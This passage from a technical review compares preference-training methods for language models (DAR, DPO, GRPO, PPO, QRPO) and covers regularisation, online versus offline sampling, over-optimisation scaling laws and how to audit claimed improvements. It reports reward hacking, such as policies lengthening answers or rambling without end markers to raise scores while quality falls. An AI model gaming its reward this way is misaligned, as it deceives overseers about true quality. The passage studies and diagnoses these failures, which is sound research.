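log(π_t/π_0) = [1 − (1 − α)^t] r/(αβ) + constant

For any α above zero, the power (1 − α)^t shrinks to nothing and the policy settles at

π_∞(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/(αβ))

The table shows A's probability in the running example at β = 1.

| Share α | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Limit |
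|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (repeated RWR) | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Once the policy stops changing, it equals π_t, so the second penalty is zero and only αβ KL(π || π_0) still affects it. The second penalty therefore controls how fast the policy moves but not where it ends, which αβ controls. Making small updates instead of fitting exactly doesn't change the end point in this example, because the update is zero only when every response has the same weight.

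He et al. argue that mixing π_t into the reference lets the policy reach high-scoring regions that a fixed reference rules out. Under these assumptions, an ordinary penalty with a coefficient of αβ has the same optimum. DAR may be a better way to reach that optimum, but it doesn't let the policy reach any region that it couldn't reach with a smaller β.

The experiments with a language model as judge used α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, so αβ was 0.005. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by one standard deviation, training to convergence would make the better one e^200 times as likely. A penalty this weak barely constrains the final policy, so the length of training must have been the main limit on how far the policy moved. Standardising the advantages weakens the penalty further as the policy's scores become more alike. The experiments with a reward model used 0.5 for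 both α and β, so αβ was 0.25 and the penalty was much stronger.

### What the cap and the ablations show

The cap makes DAR act as a filter, as it does with RWR at small β. At β = 0.05, the advantage weight reaches the cap of 20 for any response at least 0.15 standard deviations above its group's mean, so DAR is close to SFT on the above-average responses.

The cap also hides much of the regularisation weight's effect. If the batch has the same spread as the running example, B's weight stays at 20 until the log-ratio log(π_t/π_0) exceeds about 60 nats. The regularisation weight matters more for responses with scores near the mean, including every response in a group whose scores are all the same. Ties are probably common here, since the judge was asked to score each response from 1 to 10.

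This helps explain why changing β made little difference in He and colleagues' 2025 tests. Total penalties of 0.01 and 0.03 were nearly as good as the best value, 0.05, and only 0.1 was clearly worse. With a cap of 20, penalties of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 select almost the same responses, because their weights reach the cap at 0.03, 0.09 and 0.15 standard deviations above the mean. He and colleagues instead attribute the similar results to the stability of regression.

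In both versions, a cap of 20 worked better than higher or lower caps. The number of samples mattered less, and one response per prompt was nearly as good as several. The printed algorithm can't produce that result, because a single response's score is also its group's mean, so its advantage is always zero. The code presumably kept the raw score in this case and took its baseline from the batch.

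Reducing α raised win rates and made responses longer. At α = 0, where the method becomes repeated RWR with a cap, He and colleagues observed reward hacking, with needlessly long responses, 8% of which lacked an end-of-response marker. Even a small α prevented this, and that result supports the first penalty better than the theory about reaching new regions does. When they tried a policy-gradient version of the same objective without the cap, the reward collapsed during training.

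Other evidence for combining the penalties is weaker. Adding the second penalty to PPO raised its win rate over the starting model on helpfulness from 80.9% to 88.4%, or 90.4% with clipping, but Qwen2-72B-Instruct supplied the training rewards and judged this comparison. The new versions also used three times PPO's learning rate and a weaker penalty for diverging from the starting model (αβ was 0.006 and 0.009, against a β of 0.03 for PPO). A plot of reward against KL divergence also favours DAR, but DAR's horizontal axis shows the weighted mixture of its two divergences, which at α = 0.1 includes only a tenth of the divergence from the starting model.

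### How DAR compares with other methods

The main 2026 experiments used Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned separately for summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness. Qwen2-72B-Instruct scored responses for DAR and the reinforcement learning methods and labelled pairs for the online preference methods. GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained models with the starting model on 1,000 test prompts. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three seeds. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) is another pairwise loss. Best-of-n SFT is missing from the 2026 comparison, so its row comes from the 2025 version.

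| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 67.2 | 81.3 | 77.9 | 75.5 |
| Offline SimPO | 64.6 | 86.5 | 68.3 | 73.1 |
| Online DPO | 78.5 | 88.9 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| Online IPO | 76.3 | 88.2 | 84.9 | 83.1 |
| Online SLiC | 78.3 | 91.5 | 84.0 | 84.6 |
| PPO | 72.9 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 78.8 |
| Leave-one-out REINFORCE | 77.6 | 88.0 | 85.0 | 83.5 |
| GRPO | 83.0 | 86.9 | 85.5 | 85.2 |
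| Best-of-n SFT (2025) | 98.1 | 88.3 | 84.4 | 90.2 |
| DAR | 98.3 | 93.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 |

These are the best checkpoints on the win-rate curves, not the final ones. Choosing checkpoints by their test results inflates the scores of all methods, especially those whose results fluctuate.

About 70% of DAR's lead over GRPO comes from summaries, where best-of-n SFT does just as well. Length may explain part of the summary results. In the 2025 version, summaries averaged 250 characters for DAR and 409 for best-of-n SFT, compared with 162 for leave-one-out REINFORCE, and the win rates are not corrected for length. The helpfulness result is more convincing because DAR beat both best-of-n SFT and online DPO with shorter answers than either.

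A second test used Qwen2.5-7B, with Qwen3-32B as the scorer and GPT-5.1 as the final judge. DAR averaged 82.6%, leave-one-out REINFORCE 76.7%, GRPO 75.2% and PPO 65.0%. DAR led the best competitor by 11 points on summaries, again its largest lead, and by about 2 points on each of the other tasks.

The advantage was smaller with a trained reward model. He et al. trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on HelpSteer2, a helpfulness dataset, and evaluated the final checkpoints. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the length-corrected win rates against the starting model were 54.2% for DAR, 52.3% for leave-one-out REINFORCE, 50.5% for GRPO and 49.8% for best-of-4 SFT. Best-of-4 SFT made only one update per batch, while DAR made four. On MT-Bench, a conversation test graded out of 10 by GPT-4, DAR scored 8.54 and leave-one-out REINFORCE 8.41. In the 2025 version, the scores were 8.53 and 8.50, a gap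 smaller than the reported uncertainty.

None of these methods is much faster than the others. A batch took 12.5 minutes with DAR on two GPUs, 12.7 with leave-one-out REINFORCE, 12.9 with GRPO, 14.1 with PPO and 11.8 with best-of-n SFT. The loss functions differ far more than these times do, so generation and scoring probably took up most of the time for each batch.

### Online against offline preference training

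Online DPO beat offline DPO by 8 points in He and colleagues' comparison, but the two differed in their labels as well as in the age of their responses. Offline DPO used the human labels in the datasets, while online DPO used a language model's labels, which may be closer to GPT-4-Turbo's preferences.

In a cleaner comparison, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied only how many updates passed before the generating model received the latest weights. In offline training, the generating model kept its original weights throughout. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored the answers to general requests. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 (%), length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval (%), and scores on Arena-Hard.

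| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | – | 78.7 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 58.7 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
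| GRPO, refreshed every update | 58.1 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, occasional refreshing gave nearly all the benefit, and the refreshed runs differed by no more than about one standard error. On general requests, refreshing every 10 updates gave almost the same AlpacaEval result as refreshing every update, but a lower Arena-Hard score with GPT-4o as the judge. With the same judge, GRPO ranked first on Arena-Hard but last among the refreshed methods on AlpacaEval, so the results don't show which loss is better.

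Some of the gain may come from moving further from the starting model. In some configurations, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the DPO reference along with the generating model, which weakens the pull toward the starting model, as repeated RWR does. Refreshing the samples also changes which prompts are useful. In mathematics training, the researchers skipped any prompt whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, which was roughly half of each batch in the combined runs. As a model improves, new samples for a prompt it never solved before can include both right and wrong answers, which provide a usable pair.

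A smaller experiment in *LIONs* (2024) measured how much data fresh sampling saves. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was first trained by DPO on 10,000 stored pairs. One round of DPO on another 10,000 pairs of its own responses then gave about the same chat performance as training on 100,000 stored pairs. With 1,000 new pairs, the Arena-Hard score stayed at 12.7, and with 5,000 it rose to 13.4. Small online rounds barely changed the average on a set of general benchmarks, which *LIONs* attributes to self-generated responses containing no new knowledge.

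Changing the loss or model size doesn't seem to remove the gap between online and offline training. Tang and colleagues studied both changes in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), using IPO as the common method. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that their online policies had higher win rates, while their offline policies were better at telling which of two responses people preferred. A loss on stored pairs trains a policy to make this distinction.

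### Why fresh responses might help

The most developed theory concerns coverage, meaning how well the training responses represent those that the target policy favours. If the reference model produces a response A only 1% of the time, about 2% of random pairs compare A with something else. A first update that raises A to 20% raises the share of such pairs to 32%, so the next batch contains much more information about A even if that update was inaccurate.

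Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this argument in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In each round, their method samples pairs from the current policy, labels them using the true preferences and fits the DPO loss with the original reference. C measures how poorly the starting policy covers the target, and it can grow exponentially with the distance between them. Ignoring constants, reducing the error in the policy's parameters to ε takes about C/ε² stored pairs in the worst case, but about C log(1/ε) pairs in total with repeated sampling. For C = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, that is 400,000 stored pairs, compared with about 3,000 pairs with repeated sampling.

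The logarithmic rate can't continue indefinitely, because each noisy label carries limited information and even n ideal pairs leave an error of around 1/√n. The lasting benefit is that poor coverage slows learning only at the start, though the first batch must still be large enough to find some good responses. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in known features.

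This theory includes new preference labels, which most online training with reward models lacks. Labelling fresh responses with a reward model trained once on stored comparisons adds no information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues raise this objection to the claim that online samples are valuable in themselves. Coverage can explain how fresh samples help the policy reach the reward model's target, but not why that target should be better than what DPO learns from the same comparisons.

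They tested several explanations in their summarisation experiments:

- Extra training steps don't explain the gap. Online DPO made as many updates as offline DPO from the same starting point and still did better.
- Extra prompts made almost no difference. Nearly tripling the data for online DPO with reward-model labels on new prompts barely changed its win rate.
- Varied human data isn't essential. When all the comparisons came from the SFT policy's own samples, online DPO from that policy only matched offline DPO. A further round that started from the offline DPO policy still improved it.
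- Reward models ranked held-out pairs better than policies trained on the same comparisons, and they were also better at picking the best of several new samples.

The last result supports their explanation that judging is easier to learn than writing. If so, online training should help less when both tasks are equally hard. They tested this by shortening summaries to two words, and the gain from online DPO fell to about one percentage point. In another test, the reward was overlap with a human-written summary, and online DPO gave no gain.

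Both results fit the explanation, but also fit others. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so stored pairs cover them better. The overlap reward depends on a particular human summary, and the reward model can't see that summary for a new prompt, so it may score responses too poorly to help. Coverage and easier judging can also both contribute, since the reward model can supply a better target while fresh samples make that target easier to reach.

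*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that a fixed set of responses may miss failures that appear only when the trained model writes its own. If a policy learns to ramble, for example, stored pairs of concise answers contain no rambling for the loss to penalise. Fresh samples can expose such failures, but the scores still have to identify them. DAR with α = 0 sampled its own overlong responses throughout training and still learned to produce them.

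### When stored responses are enough

Stored responses work well when they already include responses the target favours. This is most likely when a stronger model wrote them or when a large β keeps the target close to the sampling policy. The lower bound from Kim and colleagues depends on the coverage of the model that wrote the data, so good responses from another source can be more useful than fresh samples from a weak policy. Matrenok and colleagues got their best chat results with QRPO by training on a stronger model's stored responses.

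Choosing the stored pairs carefully can also help. Kim and colleagues propose selecting pairs before training so that together they cover every direction in the model's features. In their theory, combining these pairs with the policy's own samples takes only two rounds, no matter how poor the starting policy's coverage is. The result relies on their linear model, and nobody knows the right features for a real language model in advance.

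How often to sample again also depends on the loss. Weighted SFT and regression with finite targets suit old responses. DPO still worked with 100 updates between refreshes of the sampler in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, perhaps because it doesn't require the sampling probabilities. Policy gradients seem more sensitive to an outdated sampler, which ruined training that didn't correct for it in Li and colleagues' puzzle experiment. However, the two experiments' tasks and learning rates were too different for a direct comparison.

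Periodic resampling seems the best default for a policy that has to improve well beyond its starting point. It adds little overhead compared with using stored responses when generation runs in parallel, and in the most controlled comparison it improved the policy almost as much as fresh sampling. The developer should keep the original model as the reference across rounds, or include a regularisation weight, so that sampling more often doesn't also weaken the constraint that keeps the policy close to the original model.

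## Checking a training run and a claimed comparison

A falling training loss is weak evidence that a model's responses are improving. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) compared the losses of models trained using DPO, IPO and SLiC with how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries, and found almost no relationship among models of the same size. The share of preference pairs that a model ranked correctly was no better at predicting GPT-4's preferences. A developer therefore has to sample responses from each checkpoint and log other quantities alongside the loss.

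### What to log

Measuring the KL divergence from the reference requires averaging log(π_θ/π_ref) over fresh responses from the current policy. At the target for β = 1 in the running example, this average is 0.44, but over stored responses from the reference it is −0.55. A negative "KL" in a training log therefore usually means that the code averaged over the wrong responses, although a small fresh sample can also give a negative value by chance.

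Effective sample size is most informative when computed before the weights are capped. In the running example, with centred scores and β = 0.1, a cap of 20 raises it from 1.0 to 2.0, but only by giving A and B the same weight. Logging the share of capped weights as well makes this visible.

For pairwise losses, the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses need separate curves, because the margin between them can grow while both fall. A fall in the log-probability of preferred responses isn't necessarily a fault, since in the 2024 experiments win rates first rose as these responses became less likely and declined only after a certain point. Reading samples is the quickest way to find out which outputs became more likely instead.

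A second reward model, which training never uses, can check the first. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an experiment that split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half, using one for training and the other for testing. Comparing their scores exposes errors that only one model makes. But if the annotators preferred long answers, both models probably learned to score them higher, so a reward model built from different data is a stronger check. The two models' scores also have different zeros and scales. Subtracting each model's average score on reference responses and dividing by its standard deviation on those responses makes the scores comparable.

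| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size near 1 | β too small for the spread of scores | raise β |
| Most above-average responses at the weight cap | weighting has become filtering | raise β |
| Preferred and rejected responses both fall, and samples get worse | pairs too similar, or training too long | remove the most similar pairs |
| Rejected responses keep falling at a steady rate | negative weights on stored responses without a limit | taper the weights |
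| KL near zero and scores flat | learning rate too low, or scores nearly tied | check the spread of scores |
| KL jumps within a few updates | learning rate too high, or a few extreme weights | lower the learning rate |
| Entropy falls quickly | probability concentrating on a few responses | strengthen the reference penalty |
| Length and score rise together | reward model favours long answers | compare scores at equal length |
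| More responses lack an end marker | policy gains score by rambling | strengthen the reference penalty |
| Training score rises, second score falls | over-optimisation | return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Importance ratios far from 1 before the first update | sampler and trainer disagree | compare their log-probabilities on the same tokens |

### When the score rises and quality falls

A single error in the reward model is enough to cause over-optimisation, where the training score keeps rising while quality falls. Suppose A deserves a score of 0 instead of 2 and the other three scores are right. The exact targets then have these averages:

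| β | KL from the reference | Training score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.08 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.49 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.84 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 1.39 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

Quality improves at first because the policy moves away from D, which really is bad. Later gains in score come from replacing B with A, which lowers quality.

The standard measurement of this effect comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every checkpoint, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models, using either PPO or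 best-of-n sampling (returning the highest-scoring of n responses without training the policy).

The gold score rose and then fell with both methods. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

PPO: d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The first formula passed a real test. Gao and colleagues chose it from data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. By simple algebra, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL where quality peaks, and PPO at e² ≈ 7.4 times. (The PPO formula can't be right close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.)

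Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. Reward models of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as much data helped a great deal, but training for four epochs instead of one didn't help. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but the quality of both peaked at almost the same KL.

Random error in the scores can't explain the decline on its own. If the training score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as quality, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality, and optimizing harder for the score still improves quality. For quality to fall, the errors have to be worse among the highest-scoring responses, as A's error is in the table.

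In the 2022 measurements by Gao and colleagues, a stronger reference penalty raised the training score at a given KL but not the gold score, so its effect on quality was like that of stopping early. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states instead that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL. The measurements contradict this, although Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on training settings. If the result holds, saving many checkpoints from one run gives much the same information about quality as running several values of β, and takes much less compute.

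### Direct preference methods over-optimise too

DPO never queries a reward model during training, so it avoids one cause of over-optimisation, but quality can still fall in other ways. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) attributes over-optimisation to reward models overrating unfamiliar responses that the policy finds by exploring. It argues that DPO is therefore immune, and reports that DPO beat PPO partly because it avoids the problem.

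In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates also rose and then fell as KL grew when they trained without a reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summarisation, using three losses and seven values of β, and measured win rates with GPT-4. With weak penalties, most of the largest models performed best after a quarter of the first epoch. The formula for PPO also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

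The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference and began to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO kept KL lower than DPO and SLiC did, and with IPO the largest model hardly over-optimised. Correcting the loss for length changed the relationship between KL and win rate but didn't remove the decline. Length still mattered, since the log-likelihood ratios of the weakest models depended on it much more than those of the stronger models did.

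When a developer labels preference pairs with a reward model, the reward model's mistakes become training labels, and the loss can also raise the probability of responses that appear in no pair.

### How much optimisation the preference data can support

The 2022 study found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a policy chooses among them using M comparisons. They prove that its average gain over the reference is at most

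σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL from the reference and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Little KL or little data can each limit the gain. With K = 2, for example, the policy can gain at most two standard deviations, however much data it has.

The returns to data are small. With p = 1 and no limit on KL, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by 24%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow as log(pM), or about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule doesn't give a starting budget. The theorem also doesn't predict a decline past that budget, because its lower bound assumes a score equal to the best estimate of quality that the data allow, and optimising such a score harder never hurts on average.

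A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores. Aouad and colleagues trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They used each reward model to choose the best of n responses to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score it reached at any n. For the smallest model, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, a line in log M 99.0%, and a line in √M only 80.3%. More comparisons therefore clearly bring steeply diminishing returns, but at this size the first two forms are statistically indistinguishable. With the larger models and noise-free labels, √log M fitted significantly better than log M.

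The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The curve may therefore reflect the value of more varied prompts as much as the value of more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also did not train any policies. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so their result does not account for problems that can arise in training.

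### Do the methods differ at equal KL?

The ideal versions of the methods hardly differ on the training score. The target π* has the highest average score of any policy with the same KL from the reference, and best-of-n comes close to it. If scores follow a normal distribution, π* raises the average score by √(2 KL) standard deviations. Best-of-1,000 has a KL of 5.9 and raises the average by 3.24 standard deviations, compared with 3.44 for π* at the same KL. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gets closer to π* by drawing the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution. In the paper's calculations, the KL of this version is never more than 0.007 nats above that of π*.

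Quality behaves much the same way. In the 2026 experiment, quality grew with data the same way under weighting by exponentiated scores as under best-of-n, with 99.1% of the variation explained for the smallest model.

In the 2022 study, PPO used much more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so comparing the two at equal KL would make PPO look very inefficient. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its KL grows roughly with log n. PPO's KL grew with about the square of the number of updates when there was no penalty. The two methods looked much more alike at equal training scores, although PPO had the lower gold score at first and later reached a higher peak.

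KL is a poor measure for comparing methods because a policy can increase it through changes that don't affect quality. Suppose each of the four responses in the running example has two equally good and equally likely wordings. A policy that always picks the first wording has a KL of log 2 ≈ 0.69 from the reference and no gain in score. The target for β = 1 raises the average score from 0.50 to 1.49 with a KL of 0.44. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

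*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) adds clipped importance ratios to DPO, a pairwise loss, and plots win rates on summaries, judged by a gold reward model, against the square root of KL. Over three seeds, the modified DPO had a higher win rate at the same KL than the other direct methods, and its win rate didn't decline under a weak KL penalty. However, it also stayed much closer to the reference model in that setting, and looser clipping increased both KL and win rate. Part of the protection against decline may therefore come from limiting how far the policy moves, which using an earlier DPO checkpoint would also do.

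These results don't show that any one of the weighted, pairwise or policy-gradient losses trains a policy to give better responses than the others at equal KL. DAR's plot of reward against KL doesn't show this either, because it omits most of DAR's divergence from the starting model. A more useful comparison would plot independently judged quality for every checkpoint separately against KL, training score and compute.

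### Testing a claimed improvement

A comparison of losses is fair if only the loss changes. Every method should train on the same responses and scores, or use the same scorer if it generates its own responses. The evaluator should be independent of the reward model used in training, and results should be corrected for length. The comparison also needs a simple baseline, such as SFT on the best of n responses, because selection alone may produce most of the gain.

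Tuning methods equally well is harder than it looks. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that in most DPO variants the gradient contains β as a factor. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 is meant to let the policy move further, but it also makes the first gradient ten times smaller. Adam, the usual optimiser, cancels much of a constant factor like this, so the effect depends on the optimiser and on other settings such as gradient clipping. Trying several values of β at one learning rate can therefore misjudge a method, so the learning rate needs its own search at each β.

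Choosing the best checkpoint on the test prompts also biases its win rate upward. With 1,000 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will appear about 2.4 points better than it is, on average. The comparison also needs several training seeds, because a standard error over prompts doesn't include the variation between runs.

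The table applies these tests to the three methods whose published results the earlier sections described.

| Test | VAR | DAR | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same responses and scores | no: VAR used reward-model scores, DPO used pair labels | same judge, but scores for DAR and pair labels for online DPO | yes: ArmoRM ranked the pairs too |
| Same tuning | same learning rates, high for DPO | wider search for DAR | same grid for every method |
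| Equal KL or compute | no | similar time per batch, unequal epochs | KL not matched, extra reference samples |
| Separate evaluator | GPT-4 judgments only | yes | AlpacaEval and LeetCode only |
| Length control | no, but lengths reported | AlpacaEval only | yes, for chat |
| Several seeds | three in the GPT-4 evaluation | three in the main tests | three for sampling answers |
| SFT or best-of-n baseline | missing from the benchmark results | best-of-n SFT | SFT on chosen responses |

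The most obvious flaw in VAR's main results is that the reward model that set its weights also scored its answers. However, answer length probably doesn't explain VAR's lead with Llama3.1-8B. Judges and reward models tend to favour long answers, and DPO after SFT wrote answers about twice as long as VAR's.

DAR learned from better labels than the online preference methods did, which could account for its lead of about 2 points over online DPO on harmlessness. He et al. checked how often their annotator, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, agreed with human choices. When it scored each response separately, as it did for DAR, it agreed 75.0% of the time on summaries, 73.3% on helpfulness and 73.9% on harmlessness. When it chose between two responses, as it did for online DPO, it agreed 71.4%, 71.2% and 67.2% of the time. GRPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE used the same scores as DAR, so the difference in labels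 doesn't affect those comparisons.

The tuning also favoured DAR. The search ranges allow 20 combinations of α and β for DAR, but only six values of β for GRPO and five for leave-one-out REINFORCE. The online preference methods mostly used settings from earlier work, but they trained for five epochs, while DAR trained for one or two. In the separate test with a trained reward model, MT-Bench answers averaged 1,358 in length for DAR and 1,580 for leave-one-out REINFORCE, so longer answers don't explain DAR's small lead there.

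QRPO has the most careful protocol of the three, and it includes a baseline of SFT on the chosen responses. On AlpacaEval, this SFT raised the Llama model's length-corrected win rate from 18.1% to 23.0% with Magpie-Air but lowered it to 9.8% with UltraFeedback. It lowered Mistral's win rate on both datasets, from 27.2% to 13.4% in the worse case. Imitating the dataset's preferred answers therefore explains little of what QRPO, DPO and the other methods achieved. SFT on the best of the model's own samples would have been a stronger baseline, especially on UltraFeedback, where most methods did best with the model's own responses.

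Matrenok and colleagues also point out that weak penalties on stored data often give the best results on a narrow task because they allow high variance, and a large search can then pick out the lucky runs. Published rankings of methods at such settings may not hold in a training pipeline that covers many tasks.

### Comparisons that aren't promoting a new loss

Researchers have less reason to tune competing losses unevenly when they aren't proposing one of them. The 2024 study of over-optimisation proposed none of them, although its lead author also led the work that introduced DPO. It tested every loss at the same values of β, and DPO and SLiC performed similarly. Its main comparison covers only one summarisation dataset and older models.

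Lanchantin and colleagues' 2025 experiments are closer to current practice, and the researchers were not promoting a loss of their own. When they trained on freshly generated responses, DPO and GRPO performed about equally well on mathematics, and each scored higher on one of the two chat tests.

A method's creators can also provide fairly neutral evidence about how its rivals compare with each other. Matrenok and colleagues cite the SimPO experiments as showing that a well-tuned DPO beats most of its later variants. SimPO's developers had an interest in SimPO coming first, but much less in how DPO compared with the other methods. The Apertus developers' test of QRPO isn't independent, because Skander Moalla, a joint first author of the QRPO paper, also co-wrote the Apertus report.
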